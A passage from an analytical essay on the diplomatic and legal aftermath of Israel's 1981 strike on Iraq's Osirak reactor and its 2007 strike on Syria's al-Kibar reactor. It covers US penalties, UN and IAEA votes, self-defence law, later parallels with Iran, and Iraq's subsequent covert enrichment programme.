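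Haig's letter to Congress said that a substantial violation "may have occurred", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Focus on Issues Pundits Ponder Next Move by Reagan Administration*. This wording met the duty to report without triggering the cut-off. On 12 June Reagan approved Haig's strategy, which was to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Three days later Allen advised Reagan that he was "not required to make a legal determination" and should treat the raid as a political question. Both memoranda are in the Wilson Center's *The Osirak Air Raid*, a collection of declassified documents.

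Reagan's officials treated Israel leniently even though they did not accept its case for the strike. Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, told a House hearing that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy and that Washington did not think Iraq was on the verge of building nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues also stressed that neither the condemnation nor the delay implied a judgement on whether Israel had broken its arms agreement, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Defended, Criticized at House Hearings on Iraq Raid*.

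The historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz argue in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* that the administration softened because it realised, from Ambassador Lewis's cable about Begin's earlier warnings, that it should have seen the raid coming. The cable probably affected the tone of the response more than the penalty, because Haig had promised Evron leniency on the morning of 9 June, before Lewis sent it.

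### Ten weeks without F-16s

On the day Washington announced the suspension of jet deliveries, Haig told Evron he was certain it would end before Begin visited in September. Evron still protested that the suspension would encourage Israel's enemies, and he began to organise a "massive response of our friends, Jews and non-Jews alike". He also suspected that Washington would soon offer to release the jets if Israel stopped opposing an American arms sale to Saudi Arabia.

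By mid-July the dispute seemed to be over. Reagan's envoy Robert McFarlane left Israel saying that he and Begin had cleared up any misunderstanding about the raid. An Israeli official expected the four F-16s, and six more then due, to leave the United States that Friday, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Israeli strain over raid on Iraq lifted, envoy says*. Then Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO) in Beirut. Reagan withheld all ten jets and soon made the suspension indefinite. Haig said that the review of the Osirak raid was largely complete but that sending such weapons would be "inappropriate" given the situation in Lebanon, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s*.

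Haig announced the end of the suspension in mid-August, citing a ceasefire on the Lebanese border as a "positive new element", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Late News Bulletin Embargo Lifted*. The administration never declared that Israel had violated its arms agreement. When Haig made the announcement, the administration had held up 14 F-16s and two F-15s, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Three F-15s Arrive in Israel*. The F-16s still could not leave, because the Americans had grounded all aircraft of that type after a fatal crash in Utah.

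The suspension lasted almost ten weeks, but only the first five were a response to Osirak, and they affected four aircraft. (The Wilson Center's account of the raid gives six, but the officials involved spoke of four.) Reagan held back more jets after Israel bombed Beirut than he had after the Osirak strike. When deliveries resumed, a PLO spokesman said that "Nobody took the embargo of the United States seriously", according to The Press' *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel* (1981). He was not a neutral observer, but Haig's assurance to Evron suggests he was right.

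On 30 November 1981 Weinberger, who in June had wanted to end all military aid to Israel, signed an agreement on strategic cooperation against the Soviet Union with Ariel Sharon, by then Israel's defence minister. Less than three weeks later Washington penalised Israel again, suspending the agreement because Israel had extended its law to the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria in 1967.

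The raid damaged American diplomacy in the Middle East. The CIA (1981) wrote on 1 July that the attack had dealt "a hard blow" to Washington's ability to unite Arab states against the Soviet Union or bring them to negotiations with Israel. According to the Wilson Center, the raid also derailed Arab efforts to mediate, on Washington's behalf, in a dangerous stand-off between Israeli and Syrian forces in Lebanon. Many Arabs assumed that the Americans had known about the attack. A heavier American penalty on Israel might have persuaded some of them otherwise, but it would have further strained relations with Begin, whose cooperation Washington needed in Lebanon and in the talks with Egypt.

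### Britain, France and the bargain over Resolution 487

The British government was angry too, but it mainly wanted a resolution that the United States would vote for. The Jewish Chronicle quotes a Foreign Office official who advised Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that "it would be right to avoid sanctions", since an American vote against Israel would have "real impact". Thatcher had little sympathy for Israel's case and dismissed its lobbyists' arguments as "unsupported".

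Haig told Evron on 10 June that the United States would veto any sanctions but would support a condemnation worded like its own. Western diplomats then persuaded Iraq and its Arab allies not to push for tough economic sanctions, and a resolution without them passed unanimously, with the American vote.

France had the strongest grievance of any Western country. Israel had killed a French engineer and destroyed a reactor that French companies had spent years building. The French government also maintained that its precautions would have kept Iraq from using the reactor for weapons. France voted for the resolution and later joined the other members of the European Community in calling the raid "premeditated and unjustified". But like its European partners, it would not vote to suspend Israel from the IAEA.

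The Security Council adopted Resolution 487 by 15 votes to none on 19 June 1981. The resolution strongly condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and described it as a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It called on Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future and "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards". It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and to "appropriate redress" for the damage.

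This last demand went further than might be expected in a resolution that the United States supported. The Israelis had learned that Weinberger wanted the council to demand inspections at Dimona and call on Israel to join the NPT. Weinberger lost the argument over military aid, but the resolution included something close to the demand for inspections. On the NPT, it noted only that Israel had not joined.

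The demands had no means of enforcement. The UN Security Council set no deadline, did not specify how much Israel should pay Iraq or who should decide the amount, and asked only that the secretary-general keep it informed. Israel has never paid the redress or opened Dimona to inspectors. In 1986 the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 41/12* recorded "deep concern" at Israel's refusal to comply. The next year, the IAEA's general conference repeated the call for safeguards by 48 votes to 29, with 12 abstentions, and noted that the council had never made such a demand of any other country. The call damaged Israel's standing and gave its critics a text to cite every year, but it did not change Israel's activities at Dimona.

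### Israel's lost IAEA aid

The IAEA was the only international body that took anything away from Israel. On 12 June 1981 its board condemned the Osirak raid and recommended that the general conference, in which every member has a vote, stop technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights. The assistance was worth about $145,000 in 1980, according to the U.S. State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981).

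Iraq spent the summer lobbying for Israel's expulsion from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The American delegation expected a suspension to need a two-thirds majority, so it tried to gather just over a third of the votes to block one. It needed the support of several Latin American governments, which did not want Israel excluded but were under heavy pressure from Iraq. The United States warned governments that it would leave the conference and reconsider its own membership in the agency if Israel lost its rights.

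The European Community offered a compromise that would have cut off technical aid to Israel, looked for ways to give Iraq more, and warned Israel of serious consequences if it struck again. Iraq rejected this as too weak. Other developing countries then changed Iraq's demand from expelling Israel to suspending it. Iraq saw that it would lose even that vote and agreed at the last minute to postpone the question for a year. The conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to stop technical aid to Israel immediately. It also asked members to stop supplying Israel with nuclear material and technology that it could use for weapons.

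The Europeans had been willing to stop the aid and abstained mainly because the resolution raised the prospect of suspension. The Americans opposed even the loss of aid. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982), their delegate said that Israel was entitled to it as a member and that his government could not agree that the raid had damaged the safeguards system. Yet in June the United States had voted for a resolution that called the raid "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime". In November, when Iraq proposed almost the same wording in the UN General Assembly, only the United States and Israel voted against it. Washington had accepted the phrase in June as part of a bargain that kept sanctions out of the resolution, and stopped supporting it when it had nothing to gain from doing so.

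The main votes show how support from Israel's allies for action against it fell away as the proposed penalty grew.

| Date | Body and proposal | For–against–abstaining | United States | European Community members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 1981 | Security Council: condemn the raid | 15–0–0 | For | For |
| 26 September 1981 | IAEA: stop aid, consider suspension in a year | 51–8–27 | Against | Abstained |
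| 13 November 1981 | General Assembly: call for an arms embargo and compensation | 109–2–34 | Against | Abstained |
| 24 September 1982, morning | IAEA: suspend Israel's rights | 43–27–16 | Against | Against, except Greece |
| 24 September 1982, afternoon | IAEA: reject the Israeli delegation's credentials | 41–39–5 | Against | Against, except Greece |

In November, the European Community abstained instead of voting no, partly in return for Iraq deleting from the draft a reference to the United States and South Africa as collaborators in Israel's nuclear work.

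### The credentials vote and the American walkout

By September 1982, when the IAEA again considered suspending Israel, Israel had invaded Lebanon, and Lebanese militiamen had just massacred Palestinians in two Beirut refugee camps while Israeli forces controlled the city. Several delegates cited Lebanon as a reason for suspension. The American delegate argued that the agency's statute allowed suspension only for "persistent" violations of its rules, and that a single raid was not persistent. The Iraqi delegate replied that the Americans were threatening to wreck the agency to protect a member that wanted to destroy it. The motion failed with 43 of the 47 votes it needed, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

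That afternoon Iraq instead proposed rejecting the credentials of Israel's delegates, the papers showing that they represented their government, on the ground that Israel had annexed the Golan Heights and Jerusalem and was occupying the West Bank and Gaza. A conference routinely approves credentials, and rejecting them takes only a simple majority. The vote was 40 to 40, so the proposal failed. After the president announced the result, Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present and wished to vote yes.

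The president, a Filipino diplomat, asked the agency's legal director for advice and then allowed the late vote. The Americans appealed against his ruling and lost 40 to 37. The proposal therefore passed 41 to 40, and the British delegation announced it was leaving. The Americans and Italians followed, as the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows. The French delegate objected to the late vote "and that point alone".

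The decision had almost no practical effect on Israel. Its delegation had already attended all but about the last hour of the conference, the decision lapsed when the conference ended, and Israel remained a member of the agency throughout. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* (1983) and Iraq's own speech suggest that the delegates were reacting to Lebanon and the occupied territories at least as much as to Osirak.

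The agency lost more money from the walkout than Israel did from the vote. The United States stopped its payments, and by February 1983 it owed $14.5 million, a hundred times the technical aid Israel had received in 1980. A congressional source told The Christian Science Monitor that the American laboratories developing inspection methods would have to break up their research teams if money did not arrive by April. Congress would release $10 million only if the agency's board certified that Israel could participate fully. Israel had never lost its membership, so the certification should have been easy, but nobody knew what wording would satisfy the senator who had written the condition.

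Reagan ended the boycott that month. Pulcini and Rabinowitz report that the administration justified returning by saying that the agency played a critical role and that there was no alternative to its inspections. The Americans had left to protest politics in a technical agency, but an agency staff member told the Monitor that the walkout had produced "more politicking, much more". For five months the United States had put Israel's position in the agency ahead of the inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The episode also gave other members good reason to expect a similar American reaction if they tried to suspend Israel again.

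### The silence after al-Kibar

Begin claimed responsibility for the 1981 raid, and Iraq had clear grounds to complain to the United Nations. After the 2007 raid, neither Israel nor Syria wanted to say what Israel had bombed. Israel's military censor barred Israeli journalists from reporting the raid except by quoting foreign media. The censor relaxed this rule in early October, after Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, but Israel still did not identify the target.

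On the day of the strike, Syria reported that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, and it then complained to the United Nations. According to NTI, it otherwise "largely refrained from comment". To protest as Saddam Hussein had done, Assad would have had to say what he had lost, and admitting that the building was a reactor meant admitting that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement. An investigation might have brought inspectors to the site before his crews had cleared the ruins. As the Israelis had hoped, silence also spared him from having to explain to Syrians why he did not retaliate.

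The few countries that protested the 2007 strike had particular reasons to object. North Korea, which had helped to build the reactor, condemned the intrusion within days. Turkey demanded an explanation after fuel tanks from Israeli jets were found on its side of the border, and Olmert later apologised for any violation of Turkish airspace. Arab governments made no effort comparable to Iraq's campaign in 1981. Unlike in 1981, the Security Council passed no resolution and the United States did not delay weapons deliveries to Israel.

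American officials briefed Congress and reporters on 24 April 2008 and said that earlier disclosure might have pushed Syria to retaliate. This fear was reasonable in September 2007, when Syrian and Israeli forces were both on alert, but it became weaker with each month that Syria did not retaliate. By May 2008 Israel and Syria were ready to announce indirect peace talks through Turkey, which would have been hard to arrange after a public quarrel over the bombing.

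Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, objected the day after the briefing. He deplored the failure to give his agency the information in time to check it, and he criticised Israel for using force before inspectors could do so. His earlier doubts about the reactor were mistaken, but this complaint was sound. The United States, itself a member of the agency, had strong evidence months before the raid. Israel could argue that telling the agency before the raid would have warned Assad, but that argument does not apply to the seven months afterwards. Staying silent during those months reduced the risk of war, but it also gave Syria time to remove the wreckage and destroy evidence.

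### Why 2007 drew less protest than 1981

Secrecy explains much of governments' silence in the first weeks after the 2007 strike. Governments rarely condemn an attack that the attacker will not confirm and the victim will not describe. But no country led a campaign to punish Israel even after the American briefing in April 2008 ended most of the secrecy, so something else must have kept governments quiet from then on.

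One likely reason is that Syria had hidden the reactor. In 1981 most speakers in the General Assembly called the raid an attack on the safeguards system and pointed out that Iraq had accepted inspections while Israel refused them. Governments could not make that argument about al-Kibar. Once the photographs were public, the IAEA directed its questions at Syria, and in 2011 its board referred Syria, not Israel, to the Security Council. India's delegate had told the IAEA in 1981 that the Osirak raid would have been "equally reprehensible" if Iraq had accepted no safeguards at all, but few governments applied that principle to the strike on Syria.

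Syria also had fewer friends in 2007 than Iraq had in 1981. Even conservative Arab states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sponsored the 1981 motion to suspend Israel, and Iraq rallied much of the developing world. By 2007 Assad was close to Iran and had quarrelled with Saudi Arabia and Egypt. He had called other Arab leaders "half-men" for their caution during Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, and many governments suspected Syria of involvement in the 2005 murder of former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri. Arab rulers who feared Iran had little reason to want a nuclear-armed Iranian ally nearby. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the secrecy, because Syria never really asked them for help.

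American opinion of the first raid had also changed. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported Israeli specialists' argument that the United States would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq without the raid. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, praised the "outstanding" operation for making the American war against Iraq easier. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how an attack that drew "near-universal condemnation" came to be seen as proof that force could stop a weapons programme without harming the attacker, though opinion has since begun to shift back. By 2007 Cheney was vice president, and even his colleagues who had opposed an American strike on al-Kibar could hardly claim to be surprised or insulted by Israel's, as Weinberger had been by the 1981 raid.

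These four explanations account better for what governments said than for what they did. Allies penalized Israel only very lightly even in 1981, when it openly bombed an inspected reactor, embarrassed Egypt and surprised Washington. The National Security Archive, in the essay republished by Shafaq News, attributes this to the close US-Israeli security relationship, which ruled out serious long-term consequences. That relationship was at least as close in 2007. Allies would probably have done very little to penalize Israel for the Syrian raid even if it had claimed responsibility the next morning. The danger in claiming responsibility was that Syria might strike back.

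Israel did not admit the al-Kibar attack until 21 March 2018, seven years into Syria's civil war, when it released cockpit footage and lifted the remaining censorship. No ally penalised Israel for the admission, and Israeli ministers used it to warn Iran. In 2025 the United States joined Israel's strikes on Iran. Elliott Abrams, who served under Reagan in 1981 and advised Bush on al-Kibar, writes in *America's Long Road from Osirak to Fordow* (2025) that Washington had condemned or tacitly approved earlier Israeli attacks, but "followed and built on" the 2025 attack on Iran.

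## Whether the strikes were lawful

In 1981 the United States voted for a resolution calling the attack on Osirak a clear violation of the UN Charter, and most international lawyers agree that it was. Allies' leniency towards Israel does not show that they thought the raids legal. The dispute over al-Kibar differs because Israel gave no legal reason for that strike and few governments objected to it.

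### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately.

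Some lawyers, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, take the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, lists reasons for this view, including that a looser rule would be less clear and might lead each of two hostile states to attack first for fear that the other would.

Other lawyers believe an older right of anticipatory self-defence survived the Charter. They take its limits from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when a British force entered the United States and destroyed a ship that Canadian rebels were using. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that self-defence required a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Under this test, the enemy's attack must be imminent and there must be no peaceful way to stop it.

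The *Caroline* test can justify a preemptive strike but not a preventive one. Many lawyers blur the distinction by calling a strike against a distant threat "preemptive self-defence". To defend the Osirak raid, Israel needed a wider right of self-defence that would let a state attack a weapons programme years before it produced a weapon.

### Israel's four premises

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN and a professor of law, set out his government's case on 12 June at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981). He invoked Article 51 and argued from Iraq's hostility, the state of war between the two countries, the reactor's start-up date and the failure of diplomacy.

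Iraq was clearly hostile to Israel. It had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, and unlike Israel's Arab neighbours it had never signed an armistice. In 1978 an Iraqi ambassador had said that "the only solution is war", and Saddam Hussein's "National Charter" of 1980 called Israel a "deformed entity" that did not count as a state. President Reagan conceded that Israel had reason for concern. But hostility does not show that a country is about to attack, and France and the IAEA denied that Iraq was using the reactor to build a weapon.

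Blum also argued that Iraq, which said it had been at war with Israel since 1948, could not claim the protection of the law of peace. Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, gave the fullest reply at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), pointing out that the General Assembly's definition of aggression includes bombardment "regardless of a declaration of war". The legal scholar Ruys adds in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (2018) that the lack of a peace treaty does not suspend Article 2(4) between states that are no longer fighting. Israel also pleaded self-defence, which it would have had little need to do if the old war had already made the raid lawful.

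The more basic flaw in the argument about timing was that it concerned how long Israel could wait before a strike would spread fallout, whereas the *Caroline* test concerns how soon the enemy will attack. Blum said that Osirak might have started up in less than a month, after which bombing it would have spread fallout over Baghdad. But in the same speech he said that Iraq could have acquired a nuclear-weapons capability "by the mid-1980s". Britain told the council that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". Otunnu added that Israel had rehearsed the raid for months, but this was a weaker objection, since a state can prepare its defence long before an enemy attack becomes imminent.

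Blum returned to the point at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) and rejected the *Caroline* test itself. He called it absurd to apply to a nuclear threat and argued that the scope of self-defence had grown with the power of weapons. He quoted a 1952 lecture in which Humphrey Waldock, who had since become president of the International Court of Justice, said that making a state wait for a perhaps fatal first blow would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter". But Waldock was describing an "assailant" ready to deliver that blow. Blum had better support from Morton Kaplan and Nicholas Katzenbach, who had asked whether a state must allow an enemy "the advantages of military build-up".

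Blum's last premise was that Israel had no other remedy, because suppliers had ignored its protests. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, replied that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted". Japan said Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Blum could cite warnings in the General Assembly, but no complaint to the agency or the Security Council. A complaint would probably have failed, because Iraq had a clean inspection record and the Soviet Union had a veto. Kirkpatrick still had the better argument, because Israel had not waited to see what France's new president would do.

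Kirkpatrick's objection, taken alone, implies that Israel could lawfully have bombed Osirak once diplomacy had failed. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* quotes a firmer American statement, that a state's capacity to destroy its neighbour "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". On this view, a state must still show that an attack is imminent, even after it has tried everything else.

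Spain warned that other countries might follow Israel's example and attack Israel's own reported nuclear capacity. Iraq could have made most of Blum's arguments equally well, since it was formally at war with Israel, and Israel was already thought to have the bomb. If those arguments justified bombing Osirak, it is hard to see why they would not also have justified an Iraqi attack on Israel's reactor at Dimona.

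### The raid's defenders and critics

Ruys reports that the American law professor Anthony D'Amato found scholars "nearly unanimous" that the Osirak raid was illegal. Georges Fischer thought self-defence required an actual armed attack. Thomas and Sally Mallison accepted anticipatory self-defence in principle, but found that Israel had relied on unverified assumptions and had not exhausted peaceful procedures.

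Matt Nydell's criticism is more damaging because he accepted most of Israel's factual claims, including that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and could not reasonably expect to stop it peacefully. He still judged the raid unlawful because it was meant to keep Iraq from gaining power in the future, and no attack was imminent.

The few defenders of the Osirak raid made different legal arguments. Neil Kaplan admitted that no Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent but argued that one could have ended Israel's existence, and that Israel had done no more than remove that threat. Yoram Dinstein relied on the existing state of war between Israel and Iraq. D'Amato rejected the plea of self-defence and argued instead that the raid had not violated Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because Israel took no territory and left Iraq's government independent. His reading would allow a state to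 bomb almost any foreign factory on the same conditions. Ruys answers that the Charter's drafting history and the International Court's *Corfu Channel* judgment support a ban on force that covers small operations too.

Kaplan makes the best of these arguments, acknowledging that the threat was distant and explaining why Israel might have been entitled to act anyway. But the argument lets each government decide for itself which distant threats are grave enough to justify a strike. Sweden told the General Assembly that such a right could extend "almost limitlessly".

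Blum asked sarcastically whether it was lawful to build a weapon that could kill several hundred thousand Israelis but unlawful to stop it. The NPT forbade Iraq to build one. But Ruys points out that general international law does not ban nuclear weapons as such, and he says that stopping their spread is a job for the IAEA, negotiations and the Security Council. This is a fair account of the law, but it is little help to a state that expects the council to do nothing.

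### Attempts to stretch imminence

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, President George W. Bush's administration made an argument much like Blum's. It proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries", and to act early against grave threats even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. Most governments that responded criticized the proposal.

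Scholars disagree about whether the United States relied on preventive self-defence when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Ruys writes that it did not plead self-defence and instead claimed authority from earlier Security Council resolutions. *Challenges to Jus Ad Bellum by CBRN Weapons* counts the United States and Australia among the states that invoked preventive self-defence. William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, defended the war but wrote that a state may not strike another merely because it "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it". American investigators later found no evidence that Saddam had held stocks of banned weapons in 2003, which shows that a government can badly misjudge a threat that has not yet materialised.

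Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, also proposed a broader definition of imminence, and Australia adopted it within months, according to *The devil is in the detail*. Wright was concerned with terrorism, and his approach makes more sense for a hidden group that may strike without warning than for a reactor, which stays in one place and takes years to yield a bomb.

### Whether silence over al-Kibar made new law

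Israel did not report the 2007 strike to the Security Council as self-defence, and the council never debated it. Israel's former leaders gave long interviews when the country admitted the attack, but Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, found no legal justification in them. She found only that the attorney general, Meni Mazuz, had helped draft the government's decision.

Some lawyers ask whether other governments changed the law by staying silent. Customary international law comes from what states do and accept as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says that silence over time can be evidence of this acceptance if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

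Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense* (2013) argues that states' silence was legally significant and concludes that the facts "probably support general acquiescence". Chachko is more cautious. She thinks Israel could more plausibly claim in 2007 than in 1981 that this was its last chance to stop an existential threat, because the Syrian reactor was secret and closer to its territory. The muted response might therefore mean that some states would tolerate a strike in such extreme circumstances.

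Kevin Jon Heller disagrees in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), arguing that other states' silence did not show that they accepted the strike as lawful. Israel had not claimed a right to bomb al-Kibar, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. He relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice refused to attribute to states legal views that they had not put forward themselves. Chachko replied that the bombing itself might have called for a protest, since the International Law Commission's commentary also covers practices that harm a silent state's interests.

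The secrecy of the 2007 strike also raises the question of whether covert action can shape customary international law. The former US Justice Department lawyer Lederman (2012) asked this in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, and Marko Milanovic answered that states make custom in public, by stating rules and responding to them. Craig Martin suggested that governments often act covertly because they know they are breaking the law. That probably does not explain Israel's silence, which was meant to let Assad avoid retaliating.

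Heller has the stronger case. Governments had political reasons to say nothing about al-Kibar, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought the law allowed. The silence was also incomplete. Andrew Garwood-Gowers pointed out in a comment on Heller's article that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, condemned the attack in 2012 as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter". The condemnation came almost five years after the attack, at a summit in Tehran, but it makes it hard to argue that states generally accepted the strike as lawful.

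### Whether Syria's breach changes the result

Syria was obliged to declare its reactor, and hiding it made a military purpose more likely. But the concealment did not make a Syrian attack imminent, because the reactor had not started up.

Breaking a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack. The IAEA can refer a breach to the Security Council, as it did with Syria in 2011, but individual states gain no right to enforce the agreement by force. Just Security makes the same argument about Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors. Israel had an especially weak claim to enforce the NPT because it had never joined the treaty, and Syria owed its obligations to the treaty's members.

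Israel has a stronger case for necessity at al-Kibar than at Osirak, because Syria kept the reactor secret and Assad might have stalled inspectors while he finished it. But Israel did not try the ultimatum that Washington preferred. The al-Kibar strike was therefore more understandable than the Osirak strike, but still unlawful under the *Caroline* test.

### The same arguments over Iran

Israel reused much of Blum's reasoning when it attacked Iran in June 2025. In a letter attached to Danon's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025), Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat", a "last window of opportunity" and diplomacy that had "proved ineffective". He did not mention Article 51, but he had one argument that Blum had lacked, because Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in April and October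 2024. Just Security objects that both barrages followed Israeli attacks, and that force in self-defence must still be necessary when a state uses it.

The United States faulted Israel in 1981 for giving up on diplomacy too soon. But the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) justified American strikes on Iran as collective self-defence of Israel and said that "peaceful measures were exhausted". After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the Mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) repeated the claim that diplomacy had been exhausted and argued that any judgement of imminence must take account of Iran's conduct over decades. Yet Israel's 2025 attack had interrupted negotiations, and Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the week after the 2026 attack began.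 According to Iran Watch, Iran told the Security Council that the 2026 attack met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defense".

By 2026 Israel and the United States had also revived a version of the state-of-war argument to defend their own attacks. The Israeli military's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) denied that Israel had started a new armed conflict, and the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) called the campaign "only the latest round" of an existing one. The department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, concluded that the United States did not have to keep reassessing whether force was necessary and proportionate.

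This argument had a firmer factual basis than Blum's, since Israel and Iran had recently exchanged fire. But it confuses the rules that apply during a conflict with the rules on when a state may resort to force. As Just Security notes, the capture of one soldier can bring the laws of war into effect, and it would be strange if that also removed the limits on resorting to force. President Trump had in any case declared an "Official END" to the fighting in June 2025.

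In 2025, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack on Iran, while France and Germany affirmed Israel's right to self-defence, according to Just Security. In 2026, Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* described a "momentous gap" between lawyers, who broadly agreed that the new attack was illegal, and the many states that reacted mildly or supported it. These reactions are better evidence of legal opinion than governments' silence after the 2007 strike, because the attackers had stated their legal grounds. But those grounds included earlier Iranian attacks and a conflict already under way, so a government could accept them without accepting a right to bomb an unfinished reactor in a country that had not attacked.

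## What happened to the Iraqi and Syrian programmes afterwards

Iraq never rebuilt Osirak. Seven months after the raid, it opened a secret office to enrich uranium instead, and by the Gulf War of January 1991 its nuclear programme employed several thousand people. Syria did not build a second reactor, and the IAEA has reported no sign that it tried.

### Iraq's secret turn to uranium

In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had kept under arrest for supporting a colleague. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without "something to deter them with", and that it would now build a weapon in secret. Jafar talked him out of leaving the NPT, arguing that Iraq should "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Iraq also turned to the KGB, which taught it to scatter its factories, mask their heat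 from satellites, and build them with walls that would blow away under bombing but leave the frame standing.

Iraq first looked for a replacement reactor but could not buy one. Its scientists compared methods of enriching uranium in the second half of 1981, and the leadership approved a programme late that year, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Albright had taken part in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War. The new office opened under Jafar in January 1982 with no more than several hundred staff, according to *Nuclear*, a chapter in the Iraq Survey Group's report. The group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

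Jafar later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar view from new Iraqi sources, including several of the programme's scientists. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields quotes her description of Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". She found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak to train its scientists in skills they could later use in a reactor without inspectors.

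Some of this testimony comes from men with a reason to present the weapons programme as a reply to Israeli aggression. Imad Khadduri, for instance, says in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program* that until the raid the scientists were "just testing the waters". But Albright's history shows that in the 1970s Iraq had already started a rudimentary laser enrichment project and work on magnets and vacuum equipment that it later used for enrichment. This research was scattered, and according to both the documents and the interviews, Saddam turned it into an organised programme only after June 1981.

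Foreign governments did not notice Iraq's weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence branch had warned in August 1981 that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to Daragahi. But in June 1983, when Jafar's office had been open for 17 months, CIA analysts wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that they still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". They believed Iraq could not make bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and that even then it would need a foreign reactor. They knew Iraq was interested in laser enrichment but thought it unlikely to succeed. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors arriving in 1991 had only press speculation and some filtered intelligence to go on. Braut-Hegghammer warns in a brief that bombing a reactor can create "a false sense of security", and the 1983 assessment is a good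 example.

### Five ways of enriching uranium

Iraq tried at least five methods, at a cost that Albright puts at more than $1 billion.

| Method | How it separates uranium-235 | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend a beam of charged atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | 8 of 90 separators installed at the main plant |
| Gas centrifuges | Spinning cylinders throw the heavier gas outwards | One machine running on a test stand |
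| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter gas passes slightly faster through a porous barrier | Largely abandoned since 1987–88 |
| Chemical exchange | The isotopes divide unevenly between two chemical mixtures | Laboratory work and designs for pilot plants |
| Lasers | Tuned light excites one isotope and not the other | No uranium separated |

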